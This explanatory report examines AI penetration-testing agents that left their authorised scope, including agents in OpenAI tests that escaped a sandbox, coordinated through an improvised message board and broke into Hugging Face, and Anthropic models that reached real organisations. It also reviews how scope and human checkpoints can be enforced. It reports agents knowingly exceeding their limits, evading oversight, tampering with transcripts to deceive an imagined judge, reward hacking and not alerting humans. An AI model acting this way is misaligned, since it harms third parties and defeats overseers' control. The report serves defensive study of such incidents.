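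On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run made themselves administrators of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and as a pivot. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued until 4 July, when the agents' heavy use crashed the store.

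OpenAI then discovered the administrator access, took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. Replacing the old store with a newly built one also erased the messages. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July.

That approval was the closest thing in the incident to a checkpoint between stages, but it was based on incomplete information. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Erasing the messages also did not change the research model, which had been in training while the earlier board and the route to the internet existed. OpenAI thinks that training had reinforced the habit of using improvised channels. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

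### From the sandbox into Hugging Face

| Time (UTC) | What the agents reached |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | the public internet, through the rebuilt package store |
| 9 July | a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, and an account at a storage service whose credentials had leaked |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face user credentials that somebody had left in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | secrets from a Hugging Face production server |
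| 11 July, 16:07 | a foothold, with their own commands running on a production system |
| 12 July | administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together, and later the company's private network |
| 13 July | private source code, before Hugging Face locked them out |

The agents first accessed Hugging Face's secrets by uploading a malicious dataset, which the company's servers processed automatically. They eventually ran commands in 41 of the containers that process datasets and took full control of at least one underlying host. They went from the first command to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with security tests.

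No single agent carried out the whole chain, so anyone reviewing a single run would have seen only part of the attack. The agent that found the user credentials also discovered the malicious-dataset method. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board, and hundreds of others then joined in. A third agent was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, on the afternoon of 11 July.

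Stopping individual runs did not end the attack either. Around 01:30 on 12 July many of the runs ended at the same time, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. All eleven main coordinators they had identified were gone by early that day. But the passwords and methods were still on the board, and agents entered Hugging Face's private network that evening.

### A wrong entry in the shared record

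The agents did not need Hugging Face to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. Wijk and colleagues understand that an agent could have submitted this flag for full marks.

The agents held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a judge would read their transcripts to check how they got the flag. OpenAI had included no such judge. The agent that started the main board passed this false belief to another agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget, in a file of notes. The second agent then sent out hundreds of assignments, many aimed at deceiving the imaginary judge. Some agents tried to build easier versions of their targets, some tampered with their own transcripts, and others looked for information about the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face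 grew out of this work.

This is a large-scale example of the unnoticed error from the arithmetic of chains. The agents' exploits worked, but their plan relied on an assumption that nobody had tested. The agents would have found it hard to test, because a run ended once the agent submitted its answer. Someone at OpenAI who knew how the scoring worked could have spotted the mistake in the notes immediately.

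Accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The analysts found an interest in the scoring program in 97 agents and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. They judged the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since another agent's records might reveal how the scoring works.

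The difference affects how far an attack is likely to spread. An agent looking for an answer key can stop when it finds one, but an agent looking for clues about an unknown judge may keep going, because almost any system might hold one. Many agents searched only on the vague chance of finding something useful. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do.

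### Agents that knew they were out of scope

One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the transcripts they checked for such reasoning, Wijk and colleagues found many similar remarks and no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

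The agents developed their own approvals, using words such as "hold", "go" and "veto". One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. In a different case, an agent announced a plan, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

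None of these approvals came from anyone with the authority to give them, but they could still mislead a reviewer. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. An AI analyst reviewing the case suggested that an earlier analysis might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change. A reviewer at a checkpoint therefore needs to know who gave each earlier approval.

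### Who noticed, and how long it took

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of these pointed to a compromise. The agents had been inside for about two and a half days, according to the company's later timeline, which skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. (OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.)

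When Hugging Face began to analyse the attack, the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands, so the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. The attacking agents were running without such safeguards.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. It discovered its agents' role through a separate attack on its own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a host and created a new administrator account. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents'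 files and asked the company about them.

If the harness had paused every run at its first connection outside the test environment, a person could have asked why an agent with no permission to use the internet was online. That would have given people much more time, because the agents reached the internet more than three days before they obtained secrets from the first Hugging Face server. A second pause, before the agents first used a Hugging Face credential, would still have come before the break-in.

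OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made this assessment afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if staff act on it. On 27 June, the staff received an alert, correctly identified its source and let the run continue.

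### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found such access in six of them. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype.

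Each model was given a capture-the-flag exercise and told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. In fact, the models could reach the internet. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed this on misconfigured third-party test environments. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, according to the passage from Anthropic's post that Willison (2026) quotes. This suggests that one exercise kept leading agents to the same place, so the six runs are not independent misjudgements.

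The earliest incident happened in April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all cyber tests that day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusion, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

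Models from Meta and Google also left their bounds in tests run by the security company Irregular. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI has also had incidents involving Irregular and AISI, which OpenAI says were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

### Mistaking a real target and disregarding a known limit

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's agents |
|---|---|---|
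| Declared bound | one specified flaw in one target program | a simulated environment without internet access |
| What enforced it | sandboxes and network controls, with a shared package store that had unknown flaws | isolation that did not work because of a wrong configuration |
| What the agents knew | many wrote that the attack was out of scope | they had been told that everything was simulated |
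| What they reached | Hugging Face, a Modal customer's application and accounts on outside services | three organisations, in six runs |
| Time until the developer knew | 12 days after the first internet access in July | about 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest case |

Anthropic's agents started out mistaken about where they were. Better judgement about permission would not necessarily have helped, because their task was to attack a simulated company. A human checkpoint could also have failed if the reviewer had relied on the same instructions. To catch this error, somebody has to check the next host's address against a record of the test machines. OpenAI's agents usually had the right information about their limits and went on regardless, so telling them the scope more clearly would probably have helped little.

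Within a single run, an agent can also go from attacking a real target by mistake to ignoring evidence that the target is real. Paganini reports that Anthropic's three models behaved differently once such evidence appeared. After that point, the agent's original instructions no longer justify continuing. A sign that a target may be real is therefore a good reason for the harness to halt the run, even if the agent still describes the environment as simulated.

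Training may make agents more likely to disregard their bounds. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a weakness in the setup, copied the hidden program and received a reward. OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing increased as training went on.

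### How often agents leave their scope

Individual incidents show that agents can leave their bounds, but not how often they do. AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet during its own cyber testing, in 10 of 122 runs (8%). A sample of this size is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. If the 19 actions had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 18 runs. Their concentration in 10 fits the earlier finding that one wrong step makes another more likely.

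Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500. That is roughly 2,000 times lower than AISI's rate, but the difference doesn't show how much safer Anthropic's agents are, because AISI counted unsanctioned actions on the internet, whereas Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, and many of the runs it reviewed may have offered no way to reach one. At Anthropic's rate, a company that ran 50,000 tests could still expect about two break-ins.

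A rate per run also assumes that the runs don't influence each other. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents that OpenAI launched used the message board. But once an agent had shown that secrets could be extracted from Hugging Face's servers, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Testing agents one at a time would not have predicted this increase.

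AISI has also measured out-of-scope attacks in a full simulation, where no real system was at risk. In September 2026 it reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for such an attack, which reaches its victim through software or a supplier the victim trusts. AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often a customer's agent would do this.

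Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's, but some of the gap may reflect ability. The rates include only completed attacks, and Astra is probably better at completing attacks of any kind, since it scored much higher on FrontierCyber. Sol might have tried nearly as often and failed more. Determining whether the newer model is less willing to respect a limit would require a count of attempts.

Operating conditions seem to make a large difference. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate can fall to less than a hundredth when the agents use the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and calls them preliminary. If the result holds, evaluators could make such tests safer without making them much less informative. They have to switch off the filters that block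 attacks, but they could probably keep the instructions to stay within bounds, because those concern where an agent may act, not how well it can write an exploit.

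## How a bounded scope is written and enforced

Human penetration testers put their limits in writing before they touch a system. NIST, the American standards institute, included a template for these rules of engagement in its 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. The client lists the addresses the testers may attack and, separately, those they may not. The two sides also agree on permitted and forbidden actions, testing hours, the machines the tests will come from, the people to call, and how the testers will store, send and destroy the data they collect. They also decide what would halt the test and how it could resume.

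NIST gives the example of a payroll database that a client might exclude because it is too important to risk. If another company owns part of the network, or several organisations share a machine, those other parties usually have to consent in writing too. Testers may depart from the rules only with specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed the rules or whoever is in command.

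### Where written rules become ambiguous

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) tries to turn a typical brief into rules that a program can apply. The brief lets an agent test all subdomains of example.com with up to 10,000 web requests, limited to the two kinds that fetch information. A human tester would ask the client about anything unclear, but a program must have an exact rule for every action. The brief identifies targets by name, while computers connect to numerical addresses, so the paper translates the names into addresses and ports. This translation is imperfect because several companies' websites can share an address and a name's address can change. The formal rules also omit the testing hours.

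More gaps appear once an agent starts moving between hosts.

| Rule | What the agent may find | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Targets: all subdomains of example.com | a subdomain that leads to a supplier's server | whether the supplier has consented |
| Exclusion: the payroll database | a copy of the payroll data on a file server | whether the client meant the machine or the data |
| Actions: log in with test accounts | an employee's password that opens six other systems | whether the agent may use it, and where |
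| Hours: 20:00 to 06:00 | its remote-control program still running on a host at 06:00 | who removes the program |
| Data: delete all copies after the test | customer records in output that the harness has sent to the model's provider | whether the provider must delete them too |

NIST tells testers to meet with the client's contact when questions about scope come up. An agent can find a host and attack it within seconds, so a meeting is possible only if something makes the agent wait. Chen and colleagues instead told their agents to treat the prompt as the declaration of scope and not to ask the user for clarification. That makes sense in a benchmark, where runs have to proceed unattended, but on a live network it would leave the agent to settle every doubtful case by itself.

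### A backup server that nobody listed

Suppose an agent is testing a client's web shop, and the scope is "all subdomains of example.com". The agent finds a password and the hostname backup.example.com on a web server it has compromised. The client chose that hostname, but the machine belongs to a cloud backup company that knows nothing about the test. Several kinds of limits might stop the agent from logging in.

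The simplest way to limit an agent's scope is to put an instruction in the prompt. Instructions are easy to write and can cover rules that are hard to program, such as the ban on destructive actions in the prompt that Chen and colleagues used. However, even an obedient agent might log in where it shouldn't because a name fits the rule.

An agent may also understand the limit and cross it anyway. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested this with 30 security tasks in which the flag was outside the permitted area, so no agent could succeed without breaking the rules. Depending on the model, agents crossed the boundary in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. An AI judge identified the crossings by reading the full record of each run. The tasks made crossing as tempting as possible, like the impossible tasks in OpenAI's tests, so agents with achievable goals would probably cross less often.

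A check in the harness works even if the agent ignores its instructions. Before each action, the harness compares the target with the list and blocks the action if the target isn't on it. *ScopeJudge* (2026) studies checks at this point because even one action outside the scope can harm a third party. The harness would block the backup server if the list contained the client's own addresses, but not if it contained names.

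The harness also has to determine which hosts an action will reach. A web request specifies its destination, but a command can start a script that contacts many hosts. Pivots make this harder. If the agent sends its command to the captured web server and that server connects to the backup company, a simple check of the command's destination shows only a permitted host. This is less of a problem with Incalmo, where the agent specifies the next host.

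### Credentials, network rules and budgets

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It is mainly about ordinary business agents, but much of it applies to testing. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the rights it needs for the task. Credentials should expire when the task is done, and any extra rights should end with the subtask that required them. The agent should not be able to change its own rights.

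The guidance also recommends checking permission at every request. In one of its hypothetical examples, an attacker compromises a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on permissions it received at the start, and poor separation lets the attacker reach other agents that handle billing and refunds.

In the web shop test, the client could give the agent an account that works only on the listed hosts and expires at 06:00. This would limit the damage if the agent misused the account or somebody stole it. It would not protect the backup server, because the agent found that server's password on the web server, and the restrictions on the agent's account don't apply to that password. To restrict such passwords, the harness would have to recognise them in the output, hide them from the model and fill them in only for approved hosts. It would probably miss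 some, since a password can look like any other string of characters.

A firewall around the tester's machine would stop a direct connection to the backup server, whatever the agent believed or its script contained. It would not stop a connection from the captured web server, which is already inside the client's network. Only the client could block that connection, and the web server may need it for nightly backups. An agent can also get out through a service that the firewall has to allow, as happened with the shared package store in OpenAI's tests.

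To contain high-risk agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating them from other systems, dividing networks so that one failure stays local, and storing logs where agents cannot alter them. They also recommend that a person approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, including sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent. By default, the agent should stop and refer uncertain situations to a human.

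Budgets limit how much an agent can do before someone checks its work. They could stop the agent from copying everything on the backup server, but not from logging in the first time, which takes only one action. A single total for the whole test is too crude, because the brief's 10,000 requests would have covered all of the roughly 9,000 queries the Equifax attackers ran. A separate allowance of, say, 20 requests for any host the client has not yet confirmed would be more useful. A time limit also falls short, because it ends the agent's run but leaves its remote-control program on the captured host.

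The agencies recommend several overlapping controls, and these work best if they fail for different reasons. If three controls each missed 10% of forbidden actions independently, only 0.1% would get past all three (0.1^3). But if the harness, the firewall and the account restrictions all use the same list, one wrong entry lets a forbidden action past all three. The agencies also warn about incomplete and outdated lists.

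It reports no tests of these measures and describes methods for evaluating agents as immature. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Taken literally, that advice would rule out using agents for most penetration tests of live systems, however well the client had written the scope.

### A signed authorisation outside the prompt

*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) argues that the harness has to enforce authorisation in code. If the scope exists only in the prompt, the client may not learn of a violation until somebody reads the report. Dos Santos proposes a digitally signed grant that names the client, the operator and the test. The grant also lists the permitted hosts, address ranges and web paths, the most intrusive action allowed, and the start and end times.

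The harness would allow an action only if the signature is valid, the grant is current, unused and issued to that harness, and the target and action fall within both the grant and the operator's settings. The agent could narrow its scope during a run but not widen it.

Dos Santos tested NeuroSploit, an open-source harness that he develops, on six cases without an AI model. NeuroSploit accepted a valid grant, rejected one that had been altered and one signed with the wrong key, and recognised an expired one. It also removed a host outside the grant from the agent's list of targets. In the sixth case, the run's main target was outside the grant, but the harness scanned it anyway and recorded the start of the run as allowed. In a real test, a typing error in the main target's address could therefore have sent the agent to a stranger's server, even with a valid grant.

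Dos Santos reports this failure and rates his own system's enforcement as only partial. NeuroSploit only partly confines the commands its agents write, so the problem with pivots remains. He also specifies harder tests but does not report running them as a set. They include a website that redirects the agent to another host, a hostname whose address changes during the run, and a hostname that leads to an outside company's machine, as with the backup server. In an archived run on a public practice website, NeuroSploit produced 27 findings in about three and a half hours, but the files from that run contain neither a grant nor a log of its actions. There is no evidence yet of how well the grant restrains an agent during a full attack.

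The current version signs the grant with a shared secret key, so the signature proves only that somebody with the key signed it. An operator who has the key could sign a wider grant than the client intended. Dos Santos recommends a private key that only the client holds, with a matching public key that the harness can use to check signatures but not create them. This would prove what the client signed, but not that the client owned everything on the list.

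### Scoring hosts that might be in scope

In a second paper, *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), dos Santos suggests using a small classifier for doubtful cases. It returns the probability that a newly discovered host is in scope, rather than writing text. In his example, the client permits all subdomains of example.com except staging.example.com, and the agent discovers internal-staging.example.com. The classifier might give this host a probability of 0.55, and the harness would then ask a person.

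The rule literally permits the new host because the client excluded only staging.example.com, so a program that matched names would let the agent attack that host. But the client may have wanted to protect all its staging systems, which are used to try out changes before they go live. Unlike a list of names, a score can express that doubt.

The 0.55 is hypothetical. Dos Santos used a classifier to assess findings, grade their severity, drop irrelevant agents, and choose and confirm attack attempts, but he did not test how well one judges scope. His main comparison was between one run with the classifier and one without it, on a practice web shop with 13 planted flaws. The run with the classifier found 9 flaws in 27 minutes, and the run without it found 10 in 32 minutes. With only one run of each, both differences could be due to chance.

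Scores are useful only if they are calibrated, so that about 55% of the hosts scored 0.55 are in scope. Dos Santos decides when a person should review a finding by weighing how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the same reasoning works for scope. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to asking a person, 10 to skipping a permitted host, and 1,000 to attacking a stranger's host. If p is the probability that the host is in scope, the expected loss is 1,000 × (1 − p) for attacking and 10 × p for skipping. The harness should therefore let the agent attack only if p is above 99.9%, skip the host if p is below 10%, and ask a person otherwise.

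No classifier's scores have been shown to be reliable enough for a 99.9% threshold. In their developers' own tests on other tasks, two classifiers had average gaps between predicted and actual accuracy of about 8 and 25 percentage points. Using these scores to authorise attacks would be premature.

Classifiers could still be used to add halts. Dos Santos lets the classifier lower confidence in a finding but not overturn a rejection by a fixed check. Applied to scope, the classifier could pause an attack on a host the grant permits but never allow an attack on a host the grant excludes. It might still miss the backup server, whose owner can't be identified from its ordinary name, so the classifier would also need ownership information, such as the client's inventory.

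### Does a tight scope make the test unrealistic?

A test that forbids weekend attacks, searches of the payroll database and entry through a supplier may miss the route a real attacker would take, because real attackers ignore the scope. NIST acknowledges part of this problem when it notes that testers, unlike attackers, often have to work within set hours. This objection to a bounded scope is strongest where the client owns all the systems involved, as Equifax did.

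Testers can sometimes report where an attack could lead without taking it further. Dos Santos proposes two severity scores for each finding, one for the harm the tester has demonstrated and one for the harm that could follow. An agent that stopped at the Equifax password file could still report that the passwords in it might open 48 unrelated databases. The second score is less certain, since some of the passwords might no longer work.

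The client can also widen the scope in stages, starting with a few hosts, reviewing what the agent finds and then adding more hosts in writing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar approach for introducing agents generally, giving them more access and autonomy over time and tightening the limits again after failures. But good behaviour at one stage doesn't guarantee good behaviour at the next. The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated. A wider network also gives agents more opportunities to go wrong.

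Staged widening also takes time. The PaperCut attacker gained control of a victim's whole Windows network as little as five minutes after breaking in. If the agent has to wait overnight for a signature, the test can't show whether the client's defenders would have stopped an attack that fast. Some parts of a realistic attack may also stay off limits. If the backup company refuses to take part, the tester has no right to attack its server, however valuable the result would be.

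A replica network avoids many of these restrictions. If the replica is isolated from real systems, the client can let the agent attack every host without pausing. According to NIST, however, test systems usually differ from live ones, so testers can miss flaws. A replica of Equifax's network built from the official documentation would probably have lacked the password file and the expired certificate. Exact copies of the servers would have included both, but also working passwords for the real network. The client would have to change those passwords before the test in case the agent escaped the replica.

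If a tight scope excludes the agent's goal, as in *ScopeBench*, the agent may break the rules to reach it. The client should therefore set a goal that the agent can achieve within the scope. For the web shop, the goal could be to find the backup password and report what the password might open, with no reward for logging in.

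## What is known about human checkpoints

Most studies of human approval involved people approving single commands or plans for everyday tasks. Few concern security work, and none of the main ones had a person decide between stages of an attack whether it should continue. Anyone assessing how well checkpoints would work has to infer it from these similar decisions.

### A checkpoint before a database

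Suppose a client hires a tester to attack its web shop with an AI agent. The scope covers the web server and the customer database behind it. The agent breaks into the web server and finds a database password in a configuration file. Using the password would begin a new stage, so the harness halts the agent.

The harness first freezes the agent's access by refusing new commands, putting the agent's remote-control program on the web server to sleep, and keeping the password where the model cannot use it. It must also halt any other agents that share the record. Otherwise, they could carry on using what this agent found, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

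Removing the remote-control program would be safer while the halt lasts, but the agent would then have to break in again, which could crash the shop. If the program stayed in place for days, real intruders could find it. The halt therefore needs a time limit, after which the harness removes the program and ends the test.

The reviewer then sees a record like this one:

| What the reviewer needs to know | In this case |
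|---|---|
| Evidence for each claimed result | output of a command that ran on the web server, and the line of the file with the password masked |
| Hosts the agent now holds | the web server, with the rights of the account that runs the shop |
| Credentials the agent now holds | one database password, which it has not tried |
| Next stage | log in to the database at a stated address and list its tables, without reading any customer records |
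| What nobody can undo | the shop was offline for 40 seconds during the break-in |

The harness should take this evidence from its own logs, because the agent's summary may be wrong. *AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025) describes agents that sometimes wrongly assumed they were already connected to the target and issued commands meant for its operating system. Such an agent could report a foothold it never had. The reviewer also has to check the database's address against the client's inventory.

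The reviewer can approve the stage as proposed or narrow it, for example to a login at 3 a.m., when few customers are ordering. If the record doesn't show which account the password belongs to, the reviewer can send the proposal back, and the agent has to find out using only the access it already has. If the database also holds another company's orders, the reviewer can stop the test. The harness then removes the remote-control program, and the client changes the password.

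A refusal should come with a reason. In AutoPentest, when the user refused a command, the agent received only a generic message saying so. An agent that isn't told why its database login was refused might look for another way into the same database.

An approval should state the host, the account, the permitted actions and when it expires, because a vague one can be read to cover more than the reviewer intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the coding agent may take its next action. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. A harness could likewise treat approval for one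 database as approval for the next. Even a precise approval protects the client only if the actions that run are the ones the reviewer approved.

### What each method costs

Suppose the whole test takes 500 actions in four equal stages.

| Method | Human time during the run | What a person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 250 minutes (500 × 30 seconds) | any action |
| Three checkpoints | 45 minutes (3 × 15 minutes) | the next stage |
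| Review afterwards | none | nothing in this test |
| Halts triggered by risk | 10 to 210 minutes, at 5 minutes per halt | actions that trigger a halt |

Checkpoints take less than a fifth of the reviewer's time that per-action approval does, but the agent takes 125 actions in each stage without anyone watching. A reviewer who tried to read all 125 in 15 minutes would have about 7 seconds for each, so a checkpoint is a poor way to find a single bad command. The reviewer's time is better spent checking the agent's claims and its next target, while the harness blocks out-of-scope actions during the stage.

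Reviewing the agent's actions after the run is enough on an isolated range, where the agent can do no lasting harm. On a live network, the client can use the review to decide what to clean up and how to write the scope of the next test, but by then the agent may already have copied the customer database.

The estimate for risk-triggered halts comes from Claude Code. Its classifier blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands over to a person. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, 500 actions would produce 2 false alarms, which would take a person 10 minutes to review at five minutes each. The system's first step, a fast filter, wrongly flagged 8.5%. Used alone, it would produce about 42 false alarms in 500 actions and require three and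 a half hours of review.

Attack agents would set off many more alarms than coding agents, because the classifier is meant to block actions that are part of the job in a penetration test, such as searching for passwords and installing lasting access. A useful trigger would have to respond to something rarer, such as the first contact with a new host, the first use of a password the agent has found, or an irreversible action. If ten actions in the test met one of these conditions and each took three minutes to review, they would add 30 minutes to the 45 spent on the three checkpoints. The total of 75 minutes is still less than a third of the time needed to approve every action.

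### How carefully people approve commands

AutoPentest provides the most direct evidence from security work, but that evidence is limited. Henke tested the system on three practice machines in June 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for two hours per machine. A person had to allow or refuse each shell command before it ran, and was to refuse only for safety reasons, mainly to keep the agent from attacking the wrong machine or knocking a service offline. Henke reports that the person "very rarely" refused, but gives no count, and suggests that future versions might be able to drop the approval step.

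A low refusal rate could mean that the commands were safe or that the reviewer had stopped reading them closely. Only a second check of the approved commands could show which. The agents attacked private practice machines and completed at most 26% of the subtasks on any of them, so they seldom reached the later steps, where a reviewer would face harder decisions. Henke describes the approval step only for shell commands, although the agents could also run Python scripts and operate a browser.

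There is much more data on programmers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so neither figure shows that users were careless.

Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

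The testers had little to lose from a bad approval, so a security professional working on a client's network would probably be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with its own classifier. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is far below the 80% assumed earlier for a reviewer who approves all 32 actions of an attack in advance. At 13.6%, the chance of at least one wrong action would fall from 27.5% to 24.2%, compared with 6.2% at the assumed rate.

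Testers also seemed to pay less attention as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Part of this drop may be a selection effect, since the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the least careful from the start. But if fatigue explains most of it, per-action approval works worst late in a long attack, when the agent holds the most passwords and can reach the most hosts.

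Adding a human review after the classifier would have helped very little. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They did even worse on these commands than on the rest, so some commands seem to be hard for both people and the classifier. A human reviewer would add more by checking information the classifier doesn't have, such as who owns a server.

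### What experienced users do instead

As people get used to an agent, they approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

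Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them. That may be right for coding, but most interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interrupting also works only if the person can react before the damage is done, and the agents in the PaperCut campaign acted far too fast for that.

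Human involvement was also lower on the most complex tasks, which include the work most like an attack, such as finding unknown security flaws. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 67% of the agent's actions on these tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see every safeguard its customers had, so the true figures may differ.

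Agents sometimes stop on their own to ask for clarification. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses are useful, but they can't replace a halt that the harness enforces, because an agent may know that it is out of scope and continue without asking, as many did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether people notice a bad plan

Approving a checkpoint is more like approving a plan than approving a command, and some evidence suggests that people take plans more seriously. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference is perhaps the best reason to think that three checkpoints would get more attention than 500 prompts. But it doesn't show that people notice dangerous plans, because a programmer may reject a safe plan to get a different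 design.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. The study gave 248 people, recruited online, six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out. Three of the plans were sound and three had faults. About half the participants could edit the plans, and about half, chosen independently, could approve or change each action during execution.

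The participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. They trusted most plans, sound or faulty. Their judgement was correct in 75% to 97% of cases for the sound plans, depending on the task and how much control they had, but in only 3% to 27% for the faulty ones. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Editing slightly improved one of the faulty plans and made the sound ones worse on average.

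Approving individual actions did help in one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate rose from 3–6% when the agent ran automatically to 22–23% when people could step in. Most attempts still failed, even though people could compare the itinerary with the request.

These results may underestimate how well security professionals would do, since the participants were not experts. Some faults were also hard to recognise. In one plan, the agent had put two currency trades into a single step, but the software could carry out only one action per step. The tutorial covered this rule, but the plan looked fine to anyone who had forgotten it. Someone reviewing an attack faces a similar difficulty. "Log in to the customer database and list its tables" sounds reasonable even if the address belongs to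 another company, so reading the plan more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

It is also unclear whether people would be more careful when more is at stake. The three tasks that people considered risky were also the three with faulty plans, so the effects of risk and plan quality cannot be separated. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, cites the study as a reason to require human approval at irreversible steps and not at routine ones. The advice is sensible, but He and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of steps.

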